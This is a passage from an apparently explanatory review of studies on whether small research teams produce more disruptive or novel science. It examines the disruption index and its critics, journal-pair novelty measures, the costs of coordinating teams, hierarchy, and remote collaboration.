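The Davis paper is an example of a more general problem. Suppose a paper has N citations and one of its references has Cᵣ. At most Cᵣ later works can cite both, so the score for that reference can't fall below a certain value:

dᵣ ≥ 1 − 2Cᵣ/N

If a paper has 1,000 citations and a reference has 150, the score must be at least 0.70, even if everyone who cited the reference also cited the paper. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper cannot produce a negative score. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones can outweigh a close connection to the work that mattered. Lin and colleagues show mathematically that oneD approaches 1 as the reference list grows, if a longer list means more obscure references and the paper's own citations stay the same.

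The inequality barely constrains the oneD score of an ordinary paper with ten citations whose references have hundreds each. It becomes important when a paper is cited much more than its sources, as famous papers typically are. This suggests oneD partly measures how well known a paper is. Large teams' papers tend to receive more citations, so the average oneD score could rise with team size even if large teams were no more disruptive.

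It also helps explain why oneD did so well in Huang and Xie's test on recognised breakthroughs. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper, so guessing would give 0.5. Across the six collections of breakthroughs, oneD's AUC was between 0.94 and 0.98, while D's ranged from 0.26 for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year to 0.79 for Turing Award papers. Huang and Xie checked that reference count alone couldn't produce oneD's high values. Citation count would be a more worrying explanation, because prize-winning papers are usually cited far more than ordinary ones.

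In their reply, Lin and colleagues tested what happens if D ignores the difference between disrupting and developing. In distinguishing 511 Nobel-winning papers from 50,000 ordinary ones, D had an AUC of 0.78 and oneD had 0.97. When they dropped the minus signs from D, so that −0.5 counted the same as +0.5, its AUC rose to 0.89. Nobel-winning papers are unusually common at both ends of the D scale, so a measure can do better on this test by rewarding both kinds of work. Of the 107 Nobel-winning papers with a negative D, 106 had a positive oneD.

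The 2019 study includes a small but more suitable test. Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars from different fields to name papers that had disrupted their field and papers that had developed it, and received 190 answers. The papers named as disruptive had an average D of 0.215, compared with −0.011 for those named as developing, and D separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83. The scholars had been shown the Davis paper as an example of developing work, so their idea of the distinction came partly from the researchers. Still, scoring the same 190 papers with oneD would test its ability to detect disruption much better than another list of prizes would.

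### Teams with equally long reference lists

In their 2026 reply, Lin and colleagues dealt with the effect of references on D by comparing papers with the same number of references, which is simpler than deleting references. They took 9.4 million journal articles published up to 2015, with citations up to 2025, and looked separately at papers with 20, 30 and 40 references. In each group, papers by teams were more likely than solo papers to be in the bottom 5% for D, meaning that they strongly developed earlier work. The difference was especially clear for teams of ten or more.

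This is good evidence that large teams produce more strongly developing work, and longer reference lists can't explain the result. It is weaker evidence that small teams are more disruptive, because showing that would require comparing papers at the top of the D scale, and this comparison is at the bottom. The groups also leave out papers with very few references, where D changes most and solo papers are overrepresented.

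The reply's claim that D has no systematic dependence on reference-list length is too strong. Huang and Xie found that D fell by about 0.017 between the shortest lists and its lowest point, and about 85% of that fall remained after they randomised who cited whom. Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend in the average D in a different sample, but an average can miss an effect like the one in the longer *PNAS* articles, where positive and negative scores both moved towards zero.

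The two sides agree that oneD also varies with the length of a paper's reference list. Lin and colleagues find that it rises with the number of references among papers with the same number of authors, and Huang and Xie report that it rises over much of the range in their data. Huang and Xie claim only that oneD removes the automatic penalty for long lists, not that it is independent of their length. Lin and colleagues suggest that this relationship could explain at least part of the apparent advantage of large teams, but they don't estimate how much.

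Both papers are recent preprints, and the replies of 2025 and 2026 share an author, Lingfei Wu, with the 2019 study they defend. On the evidence so far, Huang and Xie have shown that raw comparisons of D across team sizes aren't trustworthy, but not that large teams are more disruptive. If D measures disruption at least roughly, the negative relationship between team size and disruption is more likely than not to be real, particularly over ten years or more. The comparison at equal reference counts and the regressions with longer citation windows both support this. Confidence should be lower for computing, and for any conclusion about disruption that doesn't depend on D.

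### How large is the difference?

Even if the negative sign is right, the effect on an average paper is small. It looks large in the 2019 study because the study reports percentiles. For example, review articles have an average D of −0.0009, at the 46th percentile, while the research articles they review average 0.0008, at the 77th, so a difference of only 0.0017 covers 31 percentiles.

Comparing papers by the same author gives a better idea of how much D falls as teams grow. In Wu and colleagues' preprint, each additional author lowers D by 0.00018 in this comparison, so going from a team of two to a team of seven would lower it by about 0.0009. That is roughly half the gap between review articles and the research they review, and less than a hundredth of the average D of 0.10 for Nobel-winning papers in the 2019 data.

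Who writes a paper seems to matter too. Wu and colleagues' regressions explained much more of the variation in disruption when they controlled for the individual author. Part of this improvement is automatic, because adding a separate constant for each of millions of authors always makes a model fit the data more closely.

The size of the opposite effect, measured with oneD, is uncertain because Huang and Xie report two conflicting figures. Their main text gives a rise of 0.06 (from 0.19 to 0.25), about 0.4 of the standard deviation between papers. A caption in their supplement gives a rise of only 0.019 from solo authors to teams of ten or more. That is about a third as large and would be about an eighth of a standard deviation.

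A small average effect could still matter if a lab mainly wants rare breakthroughs. Among the most disruptive 5% of papers, there is a sixfold gap between solo and ten-author papers. But that comparison doesn't adjust for the authors or the references, and very short reference lists make extreme scores more likely. The true gap is probably smaller, but the regressions don't show by how much because they estimate changes in the average.

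### Does team size cause it?

Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the difference is a consequence of team size itself, mainly because it persists when they compare papers by the same person. In the preprint, each additional author lowers D by 0.00018 in this same-author comparison, about two thirds of the 0.00027 found when the analysis pools everyone's papers. Adding 100 topic variables based on each paper's title and abstract hardly changes the same-author figure.

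The published study repeats the comparison with 38 million authors. This required identifying which papers were by the same person, and about a fifth of the matches were wrong in a check against ORCID, a register of researchers. When the data merges two people with the same name, differences between them look like changes within one career, so these errors could make the same-author effect seem larger than it is.

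More fundamentally, same-author comparisons don't adjust for differences between one person's projects, such as a theory written alone and an experiment run with colleagues. Wu and colleagues tried to address this by separating 1,502 papers without figures, which they treated as theoretical, from 2,756 papers with figures. D fell with team size in both groups. This makes it less likely that the difference between theory and experiment explains the whole pattern, but the number of figures is a crude guide to the kind of project a paper reports.

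Huang and Xie, who found the opposite, do not claim their result is causal. None of these studies randomly assigned people to teams, so they cannot show what would happen if a particular project gained three members.

One result in the 2019 study counts against the idea that small size alone makes a team disruptive. Wu and colleagues examined 477,702 papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged money from major government funders in the United States, Europe, China, Germany and Japan. Among these papers, small teams were just as likely as large teams to develop existing ideas instead of disrupting them.

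Wu and colleagues suggest that cautious reviewers may prefer safe proposals, that applicants may write safe ones because they expect this, or that a small team may feel bound to the plan it promised. If any of these is true, freedom to take risks matters at least as much as team size. The researchers also argue that large teams have more to lose from failure, because they need a steady flow of money and success to pay their costs.

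But the funding result may be due to short citation windows. The data end in 2014, so the oldest of these papers had only ten years to collect citations. The Web of Science began recording funding systematically in 2008, so most had six years or fewer. Lin and colleagues' argument implies that this is too short to recognise disruptive work by small teams. All of these papers are now at least twelve years old, so a new analysis could check whether the funded small teams still look like the large ones.

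## Do other measures of novelty also favour small teams?

Small teams have no consistent advantage on measures of novelty. Teams score higher than solo authors on measures of unusual combinations of sources in a reference list, but small teams score slightly higher than large ones on measures of new concepts. These measures are a useful check on the disruption index (D) because they depend mostly on what a paper contains and much less on how later authors cite it.

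### Unusual combinations of journals

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) introduced the best-known measure of novelty, which uses each journal as a stand-in for an area of knowledge. A paper makes an atypical combination if it cites two journals that hardly any other papers cite together, such as a chemistry journal and a psychiatry journal.

Uzzi and colleagues listed every pair of references in 17.9 million papers and counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in a given year. To find out how often chance alone would produce each pair, they shuffled the citations between papers. The shuffling kept the number of citations that each paper made and received, and how those citations were spread over time. Each pair of journals then received a z-score:

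z = (observed count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation of the counts after shuffling

Journal pairs with a score below zero are atypical. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* but −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs of references, each with a score. The median score shows how conventional the paper is overall. If the 10th percentile is below zero, at least about a tenth of the pairs are atypical. Only 2.67% of papers in the 1990s had a median below zero, but about 41% had a 10th percentile below zero.

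The most cited papers tend to combine a very conventional core with a few atypical pairs. The table shows the percentage of papers from 1990 to 2000 that were among the most cited 5% after eight years.

| | With atypical pairs | Without atypical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half of papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half of papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Atypical pairs appeared in 36.1% of solo papers, 39.8% of two-author papers and 49.7% of papers with three or more authors. Teams of three or more were about 38% more likely than solo authors to include them. The median scores of these teams' papers were no different from those of solo papers, so the atypical pairs did not replace the conventional core.

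These percentages aren't adjusted for field, so they are weak evidence about the effect of team size. If biologists write in larger teams than mathematicians and also cite a wider mix of journals, larger teams will look more novel even if team size makes no difference within either field. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) relays a similar objection, that scores based on journal pairs ignore differences between fields and between journals. Researchers still use the measure, for instance in *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures* (2026).

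### Does novelty peak at about seven authors?

Uzzi and colleagues grouped all teams of three or more, so their result can't show whether a team of twelve does better than a team of four. *Creativity in scientific teams* (Lee, Walsh and Wang, 2015) looked at team size in more detail, using a survey of US scientists about the projects behind papers published between 2001 and 2006. It analysed 1,493 projects with at least two authors.

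They used a simpler version of the journal-pair measure, which needs no shuffling:

commonness of a pair = (N_ij × N) / (N_i × N_j)

N is the number of journal pairs in all papers that year, N_i and N_j are the numbers that include journal i and journal j, and N_ij is the number that include both. Suppose there are a million pairs, of which 10,000 include one journal and 5,000 include the other. If journals were paired at random, we would expect these two to appear together 50 times. If they appear together only 10 times, their commonness is 10/50, or 0.2. A paper's novelty is minus the logarithm of the 10th-percentile commonness of its journal pairs, so rarer pairs give a higher score.

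After adjusting for field, number of references and some features of the university, Lee and colleagues estimated this relationship for a team of n authors:

novelty = 1.08 ln n − 0.28 (ln n)² + other terms

The curve peaks at about seven authors. A seven-author paper scores about 0.2 standard deviations higher than a two-author paper, but most of that gain disappears by twenty authors.

The fall in novelty after seven authors is uncertain. The squared term, which makes the curve bend, is significant only at the 10% level. It loses significance when Lee and colleagues count everyone on the project, including technicians and students who weren't authors, or when they exclude projects that went largely as planned. Only 16% of the papers had more than seven authors, so there was little data on large teams. The result is better evidence that novelty stops rising as teams grow than that it falls.

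A team's mix of fields mattered more for novelty than its size. Lee and colleagues measured the variety of fields as 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of authors from field k. A team of four chemists scores 0, and a team of two chemists and two statisticians scores 0.5. With team size held constant, that 0.5 increase is associated with a rise in novelty of nearly 0.3 standard deviations.

Task variety also seemed to help, up to a point. The survey asked how strictly the project divided the work and whether it outsourced any to other groups. Novelty peaked when the division of labour was moderately strict, at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues suggest that specialists may struggle to combine their contributions if their roles are too separate.

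Once the regression included both kinds of variety, the estimated effect of team size nearly vanished. In the version without a squared term, it fell from 0.27 to 0.02, mostly because of the variety of fields. So larger teams appear to be more novel mainly because they bring in people from other fields, and adding a fifth chemist to a team of four chemists probably wouldn't make its work much more novel.

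The link between field variety and novelty is partly circular, because a chemist and a statistician who write together will naturally cite both chemistry and statistics journals. But the correlation was only 0.25, so the two aren't the same. Teams may also have started with an idea and then recruited people from the fields it needed.

Unlike novelty, a paper's chance of being among the most cited 1% kept rising with team size, even beyond seven authors. Variety didn't add to this chance after accounting for novelty. Lee and colleagues think larger teams have more colleagues and give more conference talks, so more people hear about their work. An eighth author might therefore bring a paper more citations without making it more novel.

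### The first use of a concept

For papers, Lin and Wu measured novelty without using references, by looking for the first title to contain each concept on a list. For patents, they looked for the first to receive each code in a standard classification of technologies.

The chance that a paper introduces a concept peaks at two authors and then falls steadily. For patents, it falls from one inventor onward. But the correlation with team size is only −0.002 for papers and −0.03 for patents, and both are statistically significant only because the samples are very large.

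When two variables are unrelated, their correlation in a sample of n papers typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. With 88 million papers, that is about 0.0001, so a correlation of −0.002 is roughly 19 times larger than chance would typically produce. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the same correlation would be indistinguishable from chance. A researcher would need about two million papers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

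The correlation for papers is nearly useless for prediction. If the relationship were linear, a paper by a team one standard deviation larger than average would have about a 0.46% chance of introducing a concept, compared with 0.47% for papers overall. Whatever the size of the team, the best guess is that a particular paper did not introduce a concept.

On average, 1.9% of patents introduce a new code, and the same calculation lowers this to about 1.5%, a fall of about a fifth. This difference is nearly useless for judging one patent, but a company with thousands of patents might notice it.

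However, the timing of the data could produce some or all of the negative correlation. Lin and Wu combine papers from 1800 to 2020 and patents from 1976 to 2020. Early papers and patents had smaller teams, and they were also more likely to be the first in the data to use a concept because fewer came before them. Comparing large and small teams within the same year would remove this problem. The measure also leaves out new ideas that never became established enough to enter a classification.

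### Novel papers take longer to be cited

Novelty often takes years to show up in citation counts. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked citations to 661,643 papers from 2001 over 15 years. They counted a pair of journals as new only if no earlier paper since 1980 had cited both, and gave more weight to pairs from distant areas. To avoid trivial combinations, they ignored the less cited half of journals and required at least one other paper to cite the pair within three years.

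Wang and colleagues found that 89% of papers cited no new pairs of journals. They called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field. One such paper reported how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, affects the activity of genes. Of its 861 journal pairs, 9 were new, and most of these linked the journal *Gene Expression* with journals on psychiatry or drugs. The paper was later among the most cited 1% in its field.

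One year after publication, highly novel papers had about 27% lower odds of being in that most cited 1% than papers with no new pairs. Their odds were 15% higher after four years and 57% higher after fifteen. The advantage came from citations in other fields, since highly novel papers weren't significantly more likely to be top-cited in their own. They were also riskier, with 15% higher odds of being among the least cited 10% instead of the middle 80%.

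The same regressions control for the number of authors. Doubling that number goes with 78% higher odds of a paper being in the most cited 1% after three years, but only 46% higher after fifteen. Early citation counts therefore exaggerate the lead of large teams, and an institution that judged projects after two or three years would tend to undervalue both novel work and small teams. These results don't show that small teams are more novel.

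Asking experts instead may not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues describe a field experiment at an American medical school in which evaluators systematically gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

### Different kinds of new idea

A paper can offer a new theory, method or result, and these kinds of novelty differ in how disruptive they are. *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (Leahey, Lee and Funk, 2023) identified what was new in a set of highly cited papers from essays that the papers' authors had written about them. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less so, while new results had no robust effect.

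This makes it less likely that solo authors' papers are more disruptive only because they contain more theory. If that were the reason, new theories should be more disruptive than other work, not less. But the essays cover only highly cited papers, and the pattern may differ among less-cited ones.

Citations seem to track different qualities from disruption. *Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) finds that papers with only new results, or with new methods and results, received more citations than papers with new theory, methods and results. Larger teams still received more citations after the analysis accounted for these differences in novelty, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding that team size raises impact separately from novelty.

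Newer measures are meant to detect novelty from a paper's text. Shibayama (2026) lists several approaches, including looking for new words, measuring how much a paper's text differs from that of other papers, and asking an AI system to rate novelty. Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2025), in *Beyond Citations*, use language-processing software to find new ideas and trace their later use. They checked their methods on Nobel-winning papers, which probably introduced important ideas, and on literature reviews, which mostly summarise existing ones. They also found that papers scoring as novel were followed by more papers similar to them, as one would expect if they were ahead of their field. These checks suggest that novelty can be detected from text, but they don't test whether small teams produce more of it.

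The table compares the team-size results, with D, oneD and citations included for contrast.

| Measure | Data | As teams grow | Size of the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical journal pairs (Uzzi and colleagues) | 17.9 million papers | Rises | Present in 36.1% of solo papers and 49.7% of papers with three or more authors |
| Rare journal pairs (Lee and colleagues) | 1,493 US projects | Rises to about seven authors, then may fall | About 0.2 standard deviations from two authors to seven; near zero after adjusting for variety |
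| New concept in a title (Lin and Wu) | 88 million papers | Peaks at two authors, then falls | Correlation of −0.002 |
| New technology code (Lin and Wu) | 6.6 million patents | Falls | Correlation of −0.03 |
| D (Wu and colleagues) | 24.2 million papers | Falls | 8.6% of solo papers and 1.4% of ten-author papers are in the most disruptive 5% |
| OneD (Huang and Xie) | 47 million papers | Rises | From 0.19 to 0.25, though their supplement gives a smaller rise |
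| Being in the most cited 1% (Wang and colleagues) | 661,643 papers | Rises | Doubling the authors goes with 78% higher odds after 3 years and 46% after 15 |

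## Is it the number of people or the way they are organised?

Organisation seems to matter as well as numbers. Teams of the same size produce different kinds of work depending on how many members help lead the research and, to a lesser extent, whether they work in the same city. But no study has shown that organisation fully explains the negative relationship between team size and the disruption index (D), and Huang and Xie dispute the relationship itself.

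Researchers have proposed several reasons why larger teams might do less original work, or less work per person. Members may spend more time coordinating. They may avoid risky projects because they have more to lose, or because they need regular successes to keep their funding. Each person may try less hard when others share the work. The group may also focus on what everyone already knows and overlook what only one member knows. These causes call for different remedies. For example, splitting a department into small groups would reduce the time spent coordinating, but it wouldn't help much if people avoid risky projects because their managers expect steady results.

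### The arithmetic of communication

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 6 people form 15 pairs and 120 people form 7,140. If the 120 people work in twenty teams of six, there are 300 pairs inside the teams, and connecting the twenty team leads with one another adds 190. The total is 490, about 7% of the 7,140.

Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and has to talk to each of their contacts for 20 minutes of it. In an undivided group of 120, each person would spend nearly 40 hours talking to the other 119, leaving almost no time for other work. With twenty teams of six, ordinary members would spend 100 minutes a week talking, and team leads, who have 24 contacts each, would spend eight hours. That would leave about 112 of the department's 120 person-weeks for other work.

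This calculation exaggerates how much communication a large group needs, because most pairs in a group of 120 never need to talk and one document can inform everybody at once. It also leaves out the disadvantages of dividing people up. In the example, 6,650 pairs lose their direct link, and a message between ordinary members of different teams has to pass through two leads. Some of the lost conversations might have produced an idea or caught an error. Dividing a department therefore saves time only if its teams rarely need each other, which a manager can't determine from the formula.

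If coordination is the cause, output per person should fall as teams grow, especially where people have to change each other's work. Software is a good test because GitHub records every change. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) studied 201 open-source projects with more than 100,000 developers. The projects were sampled from ten size bands, from 2–4 developers up to 872–1,711, because a simple random sample would have been almost all small projects. Individual productivity fell with team size, and changes in who edited whose code could explain the fall. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four different data-extraction tools and found a negative correlation between team size and productivity with each.

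Other studies disagree. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016) argues that the output of open-source projects grows more than proportionally with the number of contributors. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) describes a study that found the same in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, although the advantage began to fade above ten. Gote and colleagues show that careless choices of projects and measures can produce a spurious positive result, which is a good reason to prefer their negative result, at least for open-source software.

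It is less clear that the result carries over to research groups. Gote and colleagues count anyone who submitted code within a 42-week period as a member of the team, so a large "team" may be a small core plus hundreds of people who each fixed one bug. The core of an open-source project can write up to 90% of its code, according to *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*. Average output per person would then fall as a project became popular and attracted more occasional contributors, even if nobody in the core slowed down.

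### What Brooks's law covers

Software engineers often cite Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". The law is about projects already under way and short of time. Newcomers have to learn the code, usually from the people who would otherwise be finishing it.

Suppose five engineers have four weeks of work left when two newcomers join. For the next four weeks, the newcomers produce nothing and each takes up half of one colleague's time. The team completes 16 person-weeks of work instead of the 20 it needs, so it finishes after about 4.6 weeks. If the project had twelve weeks of work left, the same two people would shorten it to about 10.3 weeks. The break-even point in this example is six weeks of remaining work.

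So Brooks's law doesn't imply that a large department is unproductive, or that a company shouldn't hire people to start new projects. The GitHub studies test a broader claim, since they compare teams of different sizes and don't single out late projects.

Brooks also described a "surgical team", in which a few people do the central work and the rest support them. One analysis reported in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* found higher productivity in projects with a similar structure, where a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from others. This structure may help teams write software quickly, but the evidence on hierarchy below suggests it is worse for finding new ideas.

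### Effort, caution and shared knowledge

The idea that people try less hard in groups goes back to Maximilien Ringelmann, who reported in 1913 that individual productivity tends to fall roughly in line with team size. This doesn't show on its own that people make less effort, because poor coordination would have the same result. To separate the two, psychologists have had people pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling with them, and people did pull less hard. This is weak evidence about researchers, because nobody can see how hard one person in a row is pulling, whereas a paper carries its authors' names.

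Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams produce less disruptive work because they are more cautious and need funding. If large teams are more cautious, they should have fewer complete failures as well as fewer surprising successes. Citation data fit this, since solo papers are more likely than large-team papers both to go uncited and to be highly disruptive. But a large team also has more people to publicise its work, which would reduce the number of uncited papers even if the team were no more cautious.

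If the need for funding is the cause, small teams that depend on grants should behave like large ones. Wu and colleagues found that they do, although the short citation window makes the result uncertain. Comparing large teams on short grants with large teams on secure budgets would be a better test, because it would hold size roughly constant.

Their preprint also argues against ignorance as the reason large teams are less likely than small ones to build on older, less popular literature, since a large team should know at least as much of it. The members may instead be choosing safer topics, or what one of them knows may never influence the group.

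Psychologists study the effect of organisation by asking a group to make a choice, such as which job candidate to hire. They give some facts to everyone and others to only one person, so that the best candidate is obvious only to someone who has all the facts. Groups often choose the wrong candidate because they mostly discuss the facts they all have.

The closest evidence from published papers is in Wu and colleagues' preprint. Unusual combinations of journals become more common as teams grow to between eight and ten members, then become less common and eventually fall below the level for solo authors. Wu and colleagues infer that a combination of distant ideas is more likely to be published when a few members know both ideas than when the knowledge is spread across many people. This fits the experiments on groups, but the decline may also occur because large teams take on projects that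 have less use for distant ideas.

### Flat and hierarchical teams

Two teams of the same size can divide up the thinking very differently. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) studied this using 89,575 statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE* in which authors describe who did what. They looked at which of 25 common activities tended to go together. People who conceived a study often also designed it, supervised it, interpreted the results or wrote the paper, so they classed these people as lead authors. They classed those who mainly collected data, ran experiments or commented on drafts as support authors.

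The proportion of lead authors, or L-ratio, measures how flat a team is. In a team of ten, it is 0.1 if one person leads and 1 if everyone does. Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict each author's role from information such as their place in the author list, experience and earlier use of the paper's references. They applied it to 16.4 million papers. Predicted and actual L-ratios had a correlation of 0.66, so the predictions captured about 44% of the variation between teams.

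Xu and colleagues found that flat teams were more likely than hierarchical ones to write a paper in the most novel 10%, judged by unusual combinations of topics, and that their work was more disruptive. Hierarchical teams received more citations in the first ten years, but flat teams had more influence in the long run. How flat a team was still mattered when they compared papers by the same author and adjusted for team size and team members' career ages.

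This is probably the best evidence that organisation matters separately from size, but the main text shows the relationships as curves without giving effect sizes, and it describes the causality as unclear. For instance, a scientist with a detailed plan might recruit several people to carry it out. The plan could then explain both the hierarchy and the lack of novelty, and giving those people a larger say might not make the project more original.

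Hierarchy also seems to affect careers. Lead authors published more papers a year in tall teams, while support authors published fewer. The method may explain some of this difference, because the model uses the number of earlier papers to identify leads. If it finds only one or two leads in a team, they are likely to be the most prolific members. Still, Xu and colleagues reasonably worry that support authors miss opportunities to learn to lead research.

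The evidence is inconsistent on whether teams are becoming more hierarchical. Xu and colleagues report that the share of teams in which fewer than half the members lead rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. *Not Just Large* (2026), which uses 150,817 papers with contribution statements, finds that teams are becoming flatter in every country it covers. Xu and colleagues relied on predicted roles for most of the years they studied, because journals did not yet publish contribution statements. *Not Just Large* also finds that tall (more hierarchical) teams are unusually common in East Asia regardless of team size, so hierarchy isn't simply a by-product of having more people.

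A flat structure may not suit every task. *Team Power Dynamics and Team Impact* (2021) used differences in career age as a proxy for unequal power and found that flatter teams had more impact, but it cites earlier work suggesting that hierarchy can help when tasks are stable, simple and predictable.

### Teams in one city and teams spread across several

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022), a preprint later published in *Nature*, is the best-known study of remote research teams. It covers 20.1 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4.1 million patents from 1976 to 2020. It counts a team as on-site if all its members are in the same city, even if they work at different universities, so an on-site team may not share an office.

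The share of papers with a positive D falls from 28% for on-site teams to 22% for teams whose members are on average more than 600 km apart. For patents, it falls from 67% to 55%. After adjustment, the drop is much smaller, from 20.4% to 19.5% for papers and from 58.2% to 56.5% for patents. The table shows how the estimate for papers shrinks as Lin and colleagues add controls.

| Controls | Remote teams' chance of a positive D, relative to on-site teams |
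|---|---|
| None | −4.8 percentage points |
| Team size | −3.8 |
| Also before or after 2000 | −2.6 |
| Also field and author fixed effects | −1.5 |
| Also career age, mix of disciplines and strength of ties | −0.9 |

In the last of these regressions, each additional team member is associated with a 1.5-point fall in the chance of a positive D, which is larger than the fall associated with spreading the team across cities. This counts against the idea that size matters only because large teams are more spread out or more interdisciplinary, though it doesn't prove that size causes the fall.

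The remaining 0.9 points could easily come from something the regressions leave out. They don't adjust for the length of reference lists, which Petersen and colleagues show can bias D. They also divide six decades into only two periods, although remote work and citation habits both changed a lot within each. On-site teams also do better on a measure that doesn't use references, with 0.40% of their papers introducing a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of remote papers. But those are raw percentages, and remote teams are more common in recent years, when a concept is less likely to be new to the data.

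Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, tried to control for differences between teams by following the same authors before and after one of them moved to another institution. Across all teams, those spread over several institutions were 2 percentage points less likely to produce work in the most disruptive 10%. When the researchers compared each team with itself, the difference was only 0.6 points. The estimate was negative up to 2010, but positive and statistically significant after 2015.

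Chen and colleagues suggest that better technology caused the reversal, since tools such as Zoom and Slack spread in the 2010s. They also find a smaller disadvantage where more people have broadband. But their data end in 2020, so papers published after 2015 had at most about five years to collect citations, and the estimated effect of team size changes sign when the citation window is that short. It is therefore too early to conclude that remote teams have caught up.

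Lin and colleagues' evidence on roles is more informative about how distance might matter. They followed 21,373 scientists who had worked in both on-site and remote teams. These scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their on-site papers but 51% of their remote ones, while their share of experimental work hardly changed. Adjusting for field, period and team size reduced the gap in conceiving research to about 5 percentage points.

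Distance also seems to make junior and senior people less likely to conceive research together. In on-site teams, two authors were about equally likely to do so whether their citation records were similar or very different. In remote teams, the probability fell from 33% for authors with equal records to 23% when one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other.

Experiments in a laboratory and at an engineering firm with teams in five countries support part of this explanation. People were better at generating ideas in person than in virtual meetings, but the quality of the ideas they selected did not differ. This suggests that meeting in person matters most early in a project.

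In the contribution statements, the share of members who conceive the research falls from 0.9 in teams of two to 0.4 in teams of ten, so their number rises only from about two to four. The share who perform experiments stays at about 0.6, or about six people in a team of ten. Adding authors therefore tends to add more people who perform experiments than people who conceive the research, but a manager could organise a team differently.

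### Zheng and Hou's "synergy"

*Synergy, not size* (Zheng and Hou, 2025) makes the boldest claim for organisation. It concludes that "collaborative synergy" accounts for 75–85% of the relationship between team size and disruption in most fields. Zheng and Hou analysed 14.3 million papers from 1960 to 2020 in 19 fields, using the DI5 version of the disruption index and a five-year citation window.

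Zheng and Hou did not observe how any of these teams worked. They inferred the synergy of each team size from how common it was in a field, on the assumption that scientists gravitate towards sizes that work well. If L is the number of papers by teams of size g, their synergy factor R is proportional to:

g² × L

In a hypothetical field, 350 papers have one author, 300 have two, 200 have three, 100 have four and 50 have five. Multiplying each number of papers by the square of the team size gives 350, 1,200, 1,800, 1,600 and 1,250. The "best" team size is therefore three, although solo papers are the most common and the calculation uses no information about the papers' quality.

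By this method, the best size is one author in philosophy, four in physics, five in chemistry and six in biology. These figures describe each field's habits and aren't advice for a lab. If everyone in a field worked in teams that were too large, the method would rate those teams as the best.

Zheng and Hou then fitted a curve to the values in each field:

R(g) = α × g^β × e^(−γ(g − 1))

β represents the benefits of adding people, γ the effort of coordinating them, and α the overall scale. The curve peaks at β/γ authors, which is about 4.4 for geology (2.54/0.58). But the reported β for physics is about zero, so the fitted curve should fall from the first author instead of peaking at four. This matters because the mediation analysis uses the fitted curves.

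A mediation analysis splits an effect into an indirect part, which passes through an intermediate variable, and a direct part, which doesn't. Zheng and Hou report that the indirect part was 74.8% of the effect in computer science, 81.5% in physics and 84.4% in biology. Even on their own figures, "not size" is an overstatement, because team size still had a significant direct effect in 18 of the 19 fields.

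A more serious problem is that R depends only on team size within each field. Two biology papers with four authors have the same synergy score whether the authors met every day or never spoke. The regression behind the mediation result is:

D = a + b × g + c × R(g) + error

Within a field, this is a curved function of team size. A significant c shows that a straight line fits the relationship poorly. Because R contains no information about how a team is organised, c can't show that organisation matters more than size.

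Mediation in observational data would be weak evidence of causation even with a direct measure of organisation, such as hours spent in meetings. A difficult experiment might need more meetings and also be more likely to develop existing ideas. Meetings would then appear to reduce disruption even if they had no effect on it. Randomly assigning people to large and small teams wouldn't fully solve this, because the teams would still decide how often to meet.

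The blog post *Small teams disrupt?* (July 2026) noted that the preprint had not been peer reviewed and that its author knew of no independent replication. It still concluded from the preprint that size "was never the cause", which the analysis can't establish.

Zheng and Hou also report that D is 561% higher for papers with a "key author", someone in the top 10% of their field for past disruption, citations or number of papers. The percentage is large mainly because average D is close to zero. In their matched comparison, the difference was only 0.015. Authors with a disruptive record raised D by about that amount, prolific authors made almost no difference, and highly cited authors lowered it by 0.015. Who is on a team may well matter, but an author who habitually writes short reference lists could also keep scoring high on D without being more inventive.

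## Why have research teams grown, and does each newcomer have more to learn?

Research teams have probably grown partly because newcomers have more to learn, but the best estimate is that this explains only about a quarter of the growth, and that estimate covers only a few subfields of mathematics. Economists call the idea the burden of knowledge, and it is mainly the work of Benjamin Jones, a coauthor of the 2007 study of the shift toward team research. *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones 2008) starts from the fact that people must learn what is already known before they can add to it. If knowledge keeps accumulating, each generation has to train for longer, learn a narrower part of the field, or both. Specialists then need each other's help.

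Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the original idea and Stan Mazor helped him develop it, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. According to the account Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

### How the model works

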